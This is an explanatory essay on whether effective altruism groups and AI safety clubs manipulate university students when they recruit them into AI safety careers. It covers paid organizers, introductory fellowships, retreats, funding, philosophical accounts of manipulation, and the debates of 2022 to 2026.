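# Is intensive university recruitment into AI safety careers appropriate or manipulative?

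## How students are recruited and what the money does

Since 2022, people inside and outside the effective altruism movement have disagreed about whether intensive recruitment of university students into AI safety careers is appropriate or manipulative. AI safety is technical and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it, and it organizes partly through university groups. Many of its members think reducing the risk from AI is among the best things a talented graduate can do, so EA groups, and the separate AI safety clubs that formed alongside them, look for talented students early.

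The methods in dispute include paid student organizers, introductory courses, free retreats, the campus clubs that the Washington Post reported on in 2023, and the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship for high-school students. Arguments about these methods often confuse whether AI risk deserves students' careers with whether recruiters persuade students fairly, but recruiters' fairness doesn't depend on whether their cause is good.

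### From the activities fair to a job

Leila is an imagined first-year student at an American university in 2026. She meets the group at the activities fair, where other students offer her a free book and invite her to dinner. Students run the table, but an outside organization usually pays for the banner and the food. For EA groups, that organization is the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which also advises them. Its *Group Support Grants* page lists default budgets of $400 to $1,500 a year for small groups and up to $9,000 for large ones. AI safety groups apply instead to Kairos, a nonprofit that took over their funding in July 2025. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, promised each group $500 to start, then a longer-term budget that its organizers draft with a mentor.

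Leila signs up for an introductory fellowship, which is an unpaid discussion course. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* page describes the EA version. Each week for eight weeks, participants spend 1 to 2.5 hours going through material alone and 1 to 1.5 hours discussing it in a group of four to eight people, led by a more experienced moderator, for a total of 16 to 32 hours. The moderator is often another student.

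An organizer who notices Leila's interest invites her to coffee, learns what she cares about, and tells her what to apply for next. Organizers do much of their sorting of students through these one-to-one talks, which cost almost nothing. CEA counts them among a group's core activities.

The next step may be a conference such as EA Global, run by CEA, or a retreat of a few days, run by a student group or a national organization and usually free to attend. These events are expensive, and students can be invited to them early. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Dave Banerjee (2023) recalls flying to San Francisco for a conference three months after he first got involved with Columbia's EA group. He had about thirty one-to-one talks there, then went straight to a retreat for organizers who support longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. He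 became the Columbia group's president soon after he got home. He later left the movement and criticized more broadly how its courses and retreats persuade people.

Leila can now become an organizer and recruit next year's students, enter a research program, or do both. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* site also advertises the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which offers research openings to people early in their careers. A more advanced program, MATS, pairs its fellows with established mentors. She could then look for a job at a research nonprofit, an AI company, a policy organization or one of the funders themselves. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* listing includes a stream that trains junior grantmakers inside a team that gave out more than $150 million in 2025.

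The largest funder of this outreach is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has funded CEA for many years, according to Eli Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* entry lists a grant of $886,285 to Kairos in October 2024. In March 2026 the funder was still inviting proposals to help new talent into work on AI risk, in a call that UC Santa Cruz passed on to its science faculty in its *Open call* (2026) notice. Organizers call this kind of plan a funnel, because many students enter and few reach the end. Leila may deal with four or five organizations on her way through it, and much of their money comes from the same funder.

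### What would make it manipulation

People usually mean "manipulation" as a moral criticism, but philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three groups.

According to one theory, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would be the purest cases if they worked as well as people imagine, but so strict a definition excludes almost everything. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. Their definition covers a great deal, but it excludes peer pressure and nagging, which the target always notices. A definition that included every non-rational influence would make graphic smoking warnings and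 wearing a clean shirt on a first date count as manipulation.

A second group of philosophers treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator leads someone into a false belief, misplaced guilt, or too much attention to something that matters little. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. On her account, a nineteen-year-old organizer who repeats a weak argument in good faith manipulates nobody. Others, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the reasons are in fact bad, whatever the speaker believes. If they are right, the fairness of recruitment depends partly on the quality of the case for AI risk.

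The remaining theories treat manipulation as a form of pressure that falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to keep the doctor's goodwill. Because trickery and pressure can each occur without the other, some philosophers accept either as sufficient for manipulation. They must then explain what the two have in common.

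Organizers sometimes answer that influence is unavoidable because somebody has to choose the syllabus, and any syllabus favors some views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense of "nudges" (subtle changes to how a choice is presented) with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crowding to push a rival for a job out the door.

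None of these theories is generally accepted, but each points to something an observer can check. Together they give four simple tests for any step on Leila's path.

1. Is the aim disclosed? If the organizers hope that she will work on AI safety, she should hear it at the start. This test comes from the idea of hidden influence.
2. Are counterarguments given, in a form that their own supporters would recognize? A one-sided selection of true facts can still mislead.
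3. Is there time, and contact with people outside the group, to check what she has heard? Reasoning needs both.
4. Does money or status depend on agreeing? If it does, she is under pressure even when nobody intends it.

A recruiter who fails one of these tests has not necessarily manipulated anyone. He does owe the student an explanation.

### The free-spending dispute of 2022

The test about money became urgent in 2022, when the movement suddenly had far more of it. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, described the change in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). CEA's first office had been a badly lit basement room in an estate agent's, and starting salaries there were £15,000. By 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had an estimated $24 billion and meant to give away essentially all of it. His Future Fund aimed to grant between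 $100 million and $1 billion that year. MacAskill singled out community building, EA's name for recruiting and keeping members, as an investment with very high returns. He estimated that outreach costing around $200 million had brought in more than $30 billion, a figure that depended heavily on the FTX fortune.

This money paid for students' dinners, flights and weekends away. In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (April 2022), George Rosenfeld made two criticisms of the spending, though he thought it was probably good overall. The first was about appearances. He now had to answer objections to EA's ideas less often than objections to its spending, some of which came from committed members. People asked whether sending privileged students to a rented house for the weekend was really the best use of charitable money. He feared that those most bothered by this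 would leave, changing the makeup of the community.

The other charge was that money influences belief. Being an EA had once meant giving up money and some social ease, so those who joined had probably thought hard about it. Rosenfeld asked readers to imagine a freshman who learns that starting a longtermist group will bring pay, travel and resources, and to consider how long that student would spend looking for flaws in longtermism. He had spoken to several organizers who were not convinced of longtermism but pursued the funding anyway, and had heard people wonder, perhaps in jest, about pretending to be EA for a free trip. He acknowledged that these are anecdotes, but they describe a pressure that students would find hard to notice in themselves. One remedy he relayed was for funders to tell recipients plainly when a grant does not depend on their agreement.

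Some commenters on the post disagreed with him about how spending looks. One, evhub, had been put off in earlier years by EA's reluctance to spend on retreats and student groups even when the expected benefits seemed to justify it. To evhub, this reluctance looked like a show of altruism. Benjamin Todd agreed that frugality had been a hard-to-fake sign of sincerity, but pointed out that it also filtered out people from low-income backgrounds and those with dependents.

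MacAskill largely accepted the worry that people might come, without noticing, to hold whatever views helped them get funding, though he guessed that deference to admired figures was a bigger danger. He recommended "judicious ambition", which meant avoiding needless extravagance without wasting the chance to do large things. To reduce the bias in belief, he proposed a wider spread of funders, so that someone with unorthodox views could try elsewhere.

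Rosenfeld and MacAskill had mostly worried that money might bend the judgment of well-meaning people. Others in the movement replied that the greater danger was people who did not share its aims and came for the money. They argued that such people gain by hiding what they do, so they would corrupt the information everyone else relies on, and honest members would drift away. Their evidence was thin, mostly second-hand remarks about getting free things by saying a few right words. Skeptics answered that large grants were still hard to win and that funders asked for results before giving more. Both worries apply on campus, where a newcomer at a retreat cannot easily tell a convinced speaker from one who has learned what to say, and the apparent agreement of the others there helps persuade her.

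Harvard EA, a student group, anonymously surveyed participants in its spring 2022 retreat about how uncomfortable the spending had made them, on a scale of 1 to 10. Among the eighteen people who answered, the mean was 3.1, the median 3 and the most common answer 1. One person gave a 9, possibly after misreading the scale. When asked what to improve, nobody suggested spending less, and several suggested things that would cost more. When asked whether the retreat had made them want to be part of the EA community more or less, the mean answer was 8.3, and the person who had given a 9 for discomfort gave another 9.

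The organizer who reported these numbers said their main weakness was that everyone in the sample had chosen to attend an all-expenses-paid retreat. The sample therefore missed students who stayed away because the spending repelled them. The figures count against the idea that lavish retreats embarrass those who attend, but they don't rebut Rosenfeld's charge about belief, since guests would also enjoy the hospitality and want to belong if that charge were true.

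FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the fortune behind the Future Fund was lost. The fund's staff resigned and its grantmaking stopped. Open Philanthropy raised its bar for longtermist grants and expected to discontinue more projects than usual. Two years later, Rose treated the free spending of 2022 as belonging to another era. The collapse reduced extravagance, but it also removed the second large funder, and with it much of the variety that MacAskill had hoped would protect independent thought.

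### Paying the organizers

Pay for student organizers continued after FTX collapsed because most of the money came from other funders. In 2022, CEA closed its paid campus programs and directed organizers to Open Philanthropy's new University Organizer Fellowship (*CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*). Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.87 million in funding for its fellows from 2022 to 2024.

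The advertised rates were high for student work. Open Philanthropy offered full-time undergraduates in the United States $45,000 to $80,000 a year, prorated for part-timers. It did not publish the number of hours it counted as full-time. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, the range comes to $22.50 to $40 an hour. A student who organized for 15 hours a week all year would receive $16,875 to $30,000. Most grantees worked 15 hours a week or less, and few would have worked through the vacations, so the last column of the table is closer to the typical grantee's situation. A later version of the Open Philanthropy page gave undergraduates an hourly equivalent of $21 to $27, which lowered the top of the range much more than the bottom.

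| Rate for US undergraduates | Per hour | 15 hours a week, 50 weeks | 15 hours a week, 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First advertised range | $22.50–$40 | $16,875–$30,000 | $10,125–$18,000 |
| Later advertised range | $21–$27 | $15,750–$20,250 | $9,450–$12,150 |
| Banerjee's suggested rate | $15 | $11,250 | $6,750 |

Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous", though he did not give the figure. He wrote that other students run their clubs for nothing, and that a campus newspaper would surely attack the group if it learned what he earned. He did not think the money had made him take the role more seriously. Most organizers he knew of came from wealthy families, so the pay removed few obstacles for them. He proposed paying according to need, cutting the rate to something like $15 an hour, or ending the pay if a survey of organizers found little benefit.

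In the comments under his post, a former Columbia student, now a donor, went further and described a problem of adverse selection, in which the more a position pays above the going rate for campus jobs, the more it attracts people who want the money. Companies limit this problem by measuring performance and dismissing people, but a student club can do neither very well. A defender answered that the club itself paid no salaries. Organizers applied to the funder individually and were interviewed, so someone after the money would have to become deeply involved before finding out that the grants existed. This reply partly answers the concern about outsiders, but it is weaker for a member whose enthusiasm starts to cool while the payments continue.

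One commenter argued that funding can bias student organizers through cognitive dissonance. People are uncomfortable when what they say differs from what they believe, and they often resolve this by changing the belief. An organizer who expects better funding for promoting AI safety than for promoting effective altruism in general will tend to promote AI safety, and may then come to believe in it just to relieve that discomfort. If many paid organizers go on to full-time jobs in the movement, the bias accumulates there. The commenter would rather pay students too little than too much.

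Accounts differ on whether the money depended on agreement. One former organizer wrote under the same post that they were "quite certain" CEA would have paid them if they had falsely claimed to prioritize AI safety or existential risk, though they never tried it. Open Philanthropy, however, put being truth-seeking and open-minded first among its criteria for organizers, and Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, said that CEA most often turned groups down because their organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments. These are the funders' descriptions of their own standards. The fellowship was openly limited to groups on topics relevant to the long-term future. An EA group qualified whatever its organizer thought about AI, but a club devoted only to global poverty would have struggled to qualify.

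In her reply to Banerjee, McCurdy defended paying organizers, though she did not think they should expect pay by default. She had worked several part-time jobs in college, and a stipend let her spend those hours on her group instead. She declined the stipend in her last semester because she did not need the money. She sympathized with paying organizers according to need but found need hard to track, so CEA had made its own, separate stipends opt-in. CEA also held back part of the money until the end of the semester to verify that organizers had done what it required. Another organizer reported at least doubling his hours once he had funding, because the work no longer felt like a distraction from more important things.

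Open Philanthropy's own surveys support both sides. Rose reports that stipends substantively raised organizers' motivation, hours and self-reported effectiveness, and that some could not have organized without them. But organizers also said that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention them. That reluctance matters for the test of disclosure, because a newcomer who thinks her facilitator is a volunteer lacks a fact she might want when judging his enthusiasm.

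Open Philanthropy stopped accepting new applications for undergraduate stipends after December 31, 2024. Rose called the decision difficult and said the main reason was how the stipends looked, because students who already have to explain unusual ideas should not also have to defend being paid. Rose cited Rosenfeld, by then a colleague, who had made this argument in 2022. Rosenfeld had also argued that pay distorts people's beliefs, but Rose did not give this as a reason, and the survey results Rose reported do not measure this effect.

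Commenters criticized the decision on two grounds. Habryka, commenting under Rose's announcement, objected that a movement devoted to cost-effectiveness was giving up grants it considered effective in order to look frugal, and saw at least a hint of deception in that. Others worried about poorer students. Weronika, an organizer commenting on the Centre for Effective Altruism's announcement of the change, said that an Open Philanthropy grant had been the most important factor in helping her set up her group, and feared that only well-off students would now lead one. Another commenter there cited a British survey in which 56 percent of full-time undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. For such a student, 15 hours of unpaid organizing would take the place of a job.

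In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the whole program, handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, and said its view of the value of student groups had not changed. Kairos pays group expenses through a card with a spending cap and reserves stipends for selected graduate students. CEA's grants cannot pay for anyone's time. An undergraduate who runs either kind of group in 2026 is therefore normally unpaid, though the dinners and retreats she invites newcomers to are still free.

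## Do introductory courses and retreats persuade fairly?

A month after Rosenfeld criticized EA's spending, Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022) criticized how its student groups treat newcomers. Hawking had known about EA for years before starting university, but avoided the local group after seeing it offer new students a walk with a committee member, who would explain EA and give career advice. Every club was trying to seem friendly, but this one seemed to Hawking to be trying too hard, in a way that recalled student religious groups.

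Hawking reported that some organizers introduced EA by reading from a prepared script. Some recorded details of their conversations with students, without asking them, in a contact database like those sales teams use. One admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make those moves. Hawking drew on personal experience and conversations with friends and organizers, and did not estimate how common any of this was.

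The undisclosed records are hard to defend, because a student who thinks she is having a friendly coffee would want to know that someone is keeping notes on her. One commenter liked the databases but wanted organizers to use them openly and ask students what they would like to hear about. A script is less clearly unfair, since it can help a nervous speaker stay accurate. Hawking objected that people would listen differently if they knew the speech was meant to win as many converts as possible.

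### What happens when groups count converts

Hawking worried more that groups judged their success by counting highly engaged EAs, people whose career or life plans EA strongly shapes. To explain the harm, Hawking imagined two students at the first session of an introductory fellowship.

Alice has talked to communists, the alt-right and cryptocurrency enthusiasts. She expects people with a new worldview to have arguments she can't answer on the spot, because they have prepared and she hasn't. So she suspends judgment. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the facilitators thank her, fail to answer, and build their next argument on the same assumptions. Bob came to university without much direction and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments thrill him. He isn't sure how he would find out if they were wrong, and he partly wants them to be right, because then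 he would have important work and a close group of friends.

An organizer who has to show more highly engaged EAs by the end of the year will spend their time on Bob. Hawking saw this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The people who set the strategy wanted a larger movement that also reasoned well. By the time their plan reached students who had been at university for a year or so, all that remained of it was making other people enthusiastic. Choosing Bob may be right in a single case, but he may become an organizer himself and use the methods that worked on him, so over the years the movement ends up with more people like Bob and fewer like Alice.

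Organizers rarely learn about the Alices, because people who leave after one talk don't have to say why. This also makes the theory hard to test, and Hawking called it speculative. Hawking also granted that the target makes sense for AI safety, where one person working on the problem is worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who think it sounds important but don't change careers. A recruiter who cares only about AI could therefore accept much of the argument and keep the target.

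CEA did use this measure. In its *Retrospective* (2023) on a program that trained 112 organizers in fall 2022, its staff wrote that they were "quite happy" with the number of people who had become highly engaged EAs with those organizers' help and would not have done so otherwise. They added that they were exploring other metrics.

### Banerjee's eight weeks, and the five students he taught

Rereading Hawking's post helped convince Dave Banerjee that he had been "duped". Before he joined Columbia's group, he had heard a rumor that it was a cult, but a friend's weekly reports from the introductory fellowship fascinated him, and he enrolled the next spring. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he recalls knowing, at the retreat after the San Francisco conference, that he shouldn't change his beliefs much after any one conversation. But almost everyone there told him AI safety was the most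 important cause, and he went home agreeing. People in EA then rewarded him socially for saying so. Nobody had asked him to justify the belief, but when he later began to doubt it, he had to justify his doubts.

Several commenters reported the opposite experience. Senior members in the San Francisco Bay Area pressed them to explain why they worried about AI and to answer counterarguments, and did not take sloppy agreement seriously. One commenter thought that senior people ask for reasons, while student organizers and people in casual company question only unusual views and let the popular one pass. If so, newcomers meet the less demanding standard first, because students run the courses.

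Banerjee describes the course week by week, in an account he says is exaggerated. The first three weeks teach students that they can do immense good, that some charities are far better than others, and that animals deserve empathy. In the fourth week, students learn that the world might end and that they should take this more seriously than everything before it. The fifth week introduces longtermism, and students who find it strange are told to take ideas more seriously. The sixth week is about AI. In the seventh, the facilitator asks students what they think, then lectures those who criticize EA. In the eighth, students learn which conferences and retreats to attend. The students who stay are mostly those persuaded by the middle weeks. Others, who liked the material on charities and animals but not AI, may decide that they don't belong in EA.

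Someone replied that none of this is supposed to happen, because written advice from CEA and other organizers tells facilitators to guide the conversation and not to argue for a conclusion. But Banerjee's complaint was mainly about inexperienced and excited facilitators, who may have read that advice and lectured anyway. Finding out how many facilitators follow the advice would require sitting in on the sessions.

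In the last week of a course he led, Banerjee asked his five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, although neither had any background in AI. He urged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, but did not follow up with the other three.

Commenters thought this was weak evidence of bad reasoning. One wrote that two out of five is hardly groupthink, and that a better check would be whether the two could give their reasons in their own words. Another pointed out that nobody needs a degree in climate science to prioritize climate change. Banerjee had anticipated this objection by saying that mainstream causes need less evidence, but the commenter thought this merely defers to wider society, whose priorities may be no better founded.

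These are good answers to what Banerjee inferred from the vote, but they don't excuse what he did next, which Hawking had predicted an organizer would do with Alice and Bob. If only the students who receive a follow-up stay involved, a class in which 40 percent favor AI safety becomes a group in which everyone does, even if nobody changes their mind.

A student who ran the group at the University of Waterloo had seen none of these problems. That group was small, paid nobody, ran no introductory fellowship and spent its time on projects such as a cheap air purifier. The student suggested that "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" would have been a fairer title. Banerjee had acknowledged that he knew other groups only through conversations with organizers at selective American universities. But a former organizer elsewhere described an experience almost identical to Banerjee's, in a club where nearly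 every regular member focused on AI safety and few would discuss criticisms of it. Neither side has evidence from more than a few campuses.

### Do retreats weaken judgment?

Banerjee argued that retreats "disable people's epistemic immune system", meaning that they weaken the habits people normally use to resist bad arguments. In his account, a newcomer in an unfamiliar place feels less willing to stand out by disagreeing with an organizer, so she keeps her doubts to herself and may suppress them in order to belong. William MacAskill, replying under Banerjee's post, granted that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He worried that he would think differently if he had landed in a different social circle.

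Students also have little time to check what they are told. Banerjee wrote that for five days they hear confident arguments on subjects they know little about, and the event encourages them to meet people rather than read opposing views alone. Since they can't check the arguments there, they have to trust them. When they check later at home, they start from an unusually strong belief and have to argue themselves out of it, which took Banerjee several months.

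If thirty informed people in a room agree, that is some evidence that they are right. The evidence is much weaker if they all learned the argument from the same reading list, or if the organizers invited them because they agreed, and a newcomer can't easily tell whether either happened. MacAskill mentioned that most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford center with close ties to EA, were skeptical of existential risk from AI, which a student who heard only the people at Banerjee's retreat would not have guessed.

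McCurdy apologized to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's own events, but she rejected his claim that retreats work mainly by weakening judgment. She wrote that people seldom set aside time in ordinary life to think about big ideas and what to do about them. At a retreat they have that time, and they meet people who have already built careers on the ideas. She also said that the results of retreats vary widely, and that her own first few had been intense and had often made her feel she didn't belong. She had been glad to go home to another community that could push back, and she wanted every student to have one. Her advice is good, but it partly supports Banerjee's point, because if a student needs outsiders to test the ideas she heard, the retreat didn't test them enough.

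One of Banerjee's own retreats counts against his theory. He hosted newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania and failed to convince any of them to take EA seriously, so being away from home with enthusiasts is evidently not enough to convert people. He felt like a failure afterward, even though he knew that converting them wasn't supposed to be the goal.

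A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, said it deliberately made its workshops intense to make participants open to changing their minds. The commenter considered this risky, but said the staff used that openness only to teach ways of thinking. Many of the staff were convinced that existential risks mattered enormously, yet the commenter never heard them discuss how to apply the techniques to AI safety. The commenter became much less willing to see the university program continue in its existing form after learning that EA retreats used the same kind of atmosphere to promote a particular cause.

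Supporters of retreats have valued them for this power to persuade. Trevor Levin (2022) argued for holding more of them in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats*. In an EA Forum discussion, one participant said that retreats and conferences had brought them many connections but had not greatly increased their motivation or ambition. A supporter replied that retreats would not have that effect on everybody, but were much more likely to have it than almost anything else a group normally does. Another account described someone who expected a career in biosecurity but, after a single retreat, leaned toward either AI policy or work that supports the movement itself.

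Levin withdrew his endorsement on August 24, 2023, less than three weeks after Banerjee's post appeared. He partly agreed with Banerjee about the role retreats had played in the groups' problems, and had also come to think that retreats cost more than he had realized. He now wanted events with a defined purpose and audience. One example was bringing people early in their careers who are interested in AI policy to Washington to meet people who work on it, and applicants for such an event would know what the organizers hoped for.

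### Changed minds or changed membership

Banerjee tells a story of persuasion, but he suspected that he overestimated how much facilitators influence students. He guessed that people become highly engaged mostly because they arrived with a worldview close to EA's. Either explanation could produce the same group, so observing who remains at the end doesn't show which is right. Suppose fifty students start a course, and ten of them already lean toward AI safety. A year later, ten students are still active, and eight of those put AI safety first. All eight may have leaned that way on the first day, in which case the course changed nobody's mind about AI and most of the others left. Or only two of the eight may have leaned that way, and the course or its retreats persuaded the other six.

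Both things clearly happen. Banerjee and the person who gave up on biosecurity did change their minds. He also noticed that the students who didn't agree about AI safety had either come to EA already committed to animal welfare or had a strong background in biology, which suggests that groups most influence people who arrive undecided. But one organizer estimated that only 2 to 10 percent of those who start an introductory fellowship engage with EA afterward. When so many leave, those who remain can differ greatly from those who began, even if the course changes no one. That organizer's remedy was to teach newcomers the same material at a four-day retreat, which would leave them even less time to check it.

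Surveys of the movement as a whole have not settled the matter. The *EA Survey 2019 Series* notes that without data following the same people over time, it could not determine whether a shift in favored causes came from members changing their minds, from new recruits or from who happened to answer. Among respondents who reported leaving global poverty or animal welfare for another cause, more had moved to AI than to any other. But these respondents had all stayed in EA long enough to take the survey.

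To tell the two apart, a group would have to survey all its students about which problems matter most before the first session, at the end and a year later, including those who dropped out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports identical surveys given at Harvard before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with matched answers from 89 people. Matching removes the effect of who leaves but not of who chose to come, and a survey on the day can't show whether a change lasts. A course with more applicants than places could go further by admitting students by lottery and comparing them with those who missed out.

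Such a trial would measure how much a course persuades, but not how fairly, since both good and bad arguments can change minds. To judge fairness, someone would also have to ask the students for the best case against their new view. One commenter on Banerjee's post had asked this of people who had devoted their careers to longtermist work on AI, and none could say much.

If selection explains most of the agreement, fewer students were talked into their views, but Hawking's complaint still applies because it was about selection. Selection also misleads newcomers, who will naturally take a group's shared worry about AI as a sign that the arguments are strong, when it may only mean that the people who disagreed have left.

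### What CEA changed, and the dispute in 2026

In 2023, MacAskill proposed giving AI safety its own movement so that EA could keep asking how to do the most good without one answer taking over. He also thought that local groups would always find it easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who had thought hard and reached their own conclusions. One commenter, who had come to AI safety through EA's principles, thought that pushing such people out would betray those principles. Another feared that separation would make each side less intellectually diverse. CEA made a partial separation. It tried out support for AI safety groups within its mentoring program, then spun that work off as Kairos so that it could concentrate on groups devoted to EA's general principles.

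Eight weeks after Banerjee's post, Pijpers, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) reported in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* that CEA had raised its bar for the organizers it supports. They attributed this to the fall in funding, not to the criticism. They turned down most unsuccessful applicants for a weak command of the ideas, much the same reason McCurdy had given Banerjee. She had told him that interviewers test this by putting several counterarguments to the applicant, and that they sometimes get it wrong. Pijpers and colleagues' reasons for working at universities included that students are still deciding what to do with their lives and are often open to new ideas and communities, which critics of the courses would cite as reasons for care.

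Retreats continued, with more varied aims. By September 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism was describing participant-led retreats, purely social retreats, and retreats where recent graduates of the introductory fellowship work on their career plans. *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* (Farestvedt 2024) drew on conversations about fifteen retreats and on their budgets and feedback surveys. We can learn from these sources whether participants were satisfied, but they tell us little about whether participants reasoned well. Some retreats are now very small. In *Reflections on the EA Bath Retreat 2026*, a student organizer described one for nine people who all knew one another, and wished for a larger group with more varied opinions.

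Critics still complained that the courses don't disclose where they lead. The post *Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?* described a "bait and switch", in which newcomers hear that EA is neutral between causes and later discover that most of the funding and opportunities are in longtermist work, especially on AI and biosecurity. The proposed fix was to show students how the money is divided during the introductory course. This would take little effort, and it would also answer those who think AI deserves to dominate EA. One commenter had told them in 2023 that a group may favor AI as heavily as it likes, as long as it doesn't present itself as open to every cause.

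Meanwhile, CEA made growth a central goal. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) gives these counts for the student groups CEA supports. The "pilot" universities are a small set that receives extra help.

| People counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attended introductory events, pilot universities | 205 | 638 |
| Finished an introductory fellowship, pilot universities | 113 | 235 |
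| Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 |
| Attended introductory events, other supported groups | about 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| Finished an introductory fellowship, other supported groups | about 650 | about 700 |
| Highly engaged members, other supported groups | about 200 | about 275 |

Part of the increase comes from CEA supporting more groups. CEA was still counting highly engaged members almost four years after Hawking's post, though with more safeguards. Li and colleagues wrote that they do not lower program standards or dilute EA's ideas to meet targets, and that they watch for damage to the movement's culture and reasoning. They also count former participants who now hold high-impact jobs, but do not claim that CEA's programs caused all those career changes.

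On May 28, 2026, former CEA employee hbesceli (2026) objected to the whole approach in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, arguing that a funnel can't be an open inquiry if its designers already know where people should end up. He managed CEA's grants to community builders from 2018 to 2021 and judged groups mainly by examples of members who went on to promising jobs, which he now considers a mistake. The organizers he funded also advised members on their careers, so their funding depended partly on what those members decided. He compared them to a university guidance counselor whose job depends on students entering particular careers. He says he can't tell how much the incentive distorted the advice, and he doesn't know how common the practice is today. But he ran the system himself, so he is a better witness to the incentive than Hawking or Banerjee could be.

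McCurdy, who now leads CEA's work on growth, replied that a question nobody acts on helps no one. She wrote that CEA needs some measure of whether people act, even though every measure carries the risk Hawking described, and she asked for evidence of where growth was doing harm. Richard Chappell added that if EA works well, failing to grow would be a great loss. Arden Koehler thought members had less time for open-ended debate because they expected powerful AI sooner, and that this was a legitimate reason to debate less.

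Tristan Katz compared organizers to science teachers, who explain how a cell works, encourage students to question it, and may suggest a career in climate science. He saw nothing wrong with directing people into AI safety in the same way. When Euan McLean asked whether EA's answers were as certain as cell biology, Katz said economics or conservation biology might be a closer comparison. Another commenter, Arepo, denied that the arguments for AI catastrophe come anywhere near the standard of economics, and noted that economists vigorously dispute them. How far a teacher may steer students depends on how settled the subject is, so whether the organizers' methods are fair depends partly on how strong the arguments for AI catastrophe are.

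Félix Dorn, who works in communications, defended persuasion more bluntly. He saw no point in giving newcomers a full picture of EA, "warts and all", because they do not yet care about it. He wrote that a movement usually has to use techniques such as social proof (showing people that others have already joined) to be heard at all. Banerjee says such techniques led him to believe in AI safety, though they may still be sound marketing.

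hbesceli had a simpler suggestion for anyone whose real aim is to move people into favored fields, AI safety above all. It would be more honest, he wrote, to recruit for those fields directly.

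## AI safety clubs, by their own account and in the press

When hbesceli suggested recruiting directly for AI safety, some students had already been doing it for four years. In spring 2022, Stanford's EA organizers split off a separate club, Stanford AI Alignment ("alignment" is the work of making AI systems do what people intend). One of them, Gabriel Mukobi, explained why in *The Tree of Life* (2022). The EA group had been spending more and more of its time on AI, and some members felt the group had no room left for other causes. Emails advertising a speaker on AI had also brought in students the organizers had never met, some of whom had heard of the EA introductory fellowship and decided not to apply. Mukobi concluded that people don't need an EA mindset to work on AI safety, and planned to reach such students "without the direct EA association".

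An AI safety club is named for the cause it favors, so nobody can accuse it of pretending to be neutral between causes. But its members have little reason to spend a week asking whether malaria matters more than AI. A student who joins will learn a lot about AI safety but may get no help deciding whether to spend her career on it.

### Harvard and MIT in 2022

*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), written by the organizers, describes the clubs' first large recruiting season. In three months, a weekly reading group of about fifteen students grew into two large clubs. More than 230 people applied for the introductory course and about 130 enrolled. About 60 of them, or 46 percent, were still attending when the organizers wrote the update. A smaller course on AI governance, which covers law and policy, kept 14 of its 15 participants.

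The organizers advertised on the course sites and mailing lists of advanced computer science and math classes. They also asked well-connected students to recommend the course to their friends, preferably by direct message. If Leila were taking one of those classes, she might first hear of the club from a friend in her problem-set group. The friend might be sincere, but Leila would want to know that an organizer had asked the friend to message her.

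Once students had enrolled, the organizers gave special attention to those who were both enthusiastic and technically skilled, and introduced them to leading professionals. Some of these introductions happened at two retreats. The 85 people who attended included facilitators, research mentors and guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, so that figure can't be compared with the 60 who stayed in the course. Several participants at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in the field. Spending the weekend with possible employers and the main funder was a good way to learn about the career, but it also made it awkward for participants to say that the case for it seemed weak.

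These courses were better set up for debate than the EA courses that Banerjee criticized. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were doctoral students, so they were more likely to have an answer when someone disputed an assumption. Participants also did the readings during the two-hour meetings, so everyone had read the argument under discussion.

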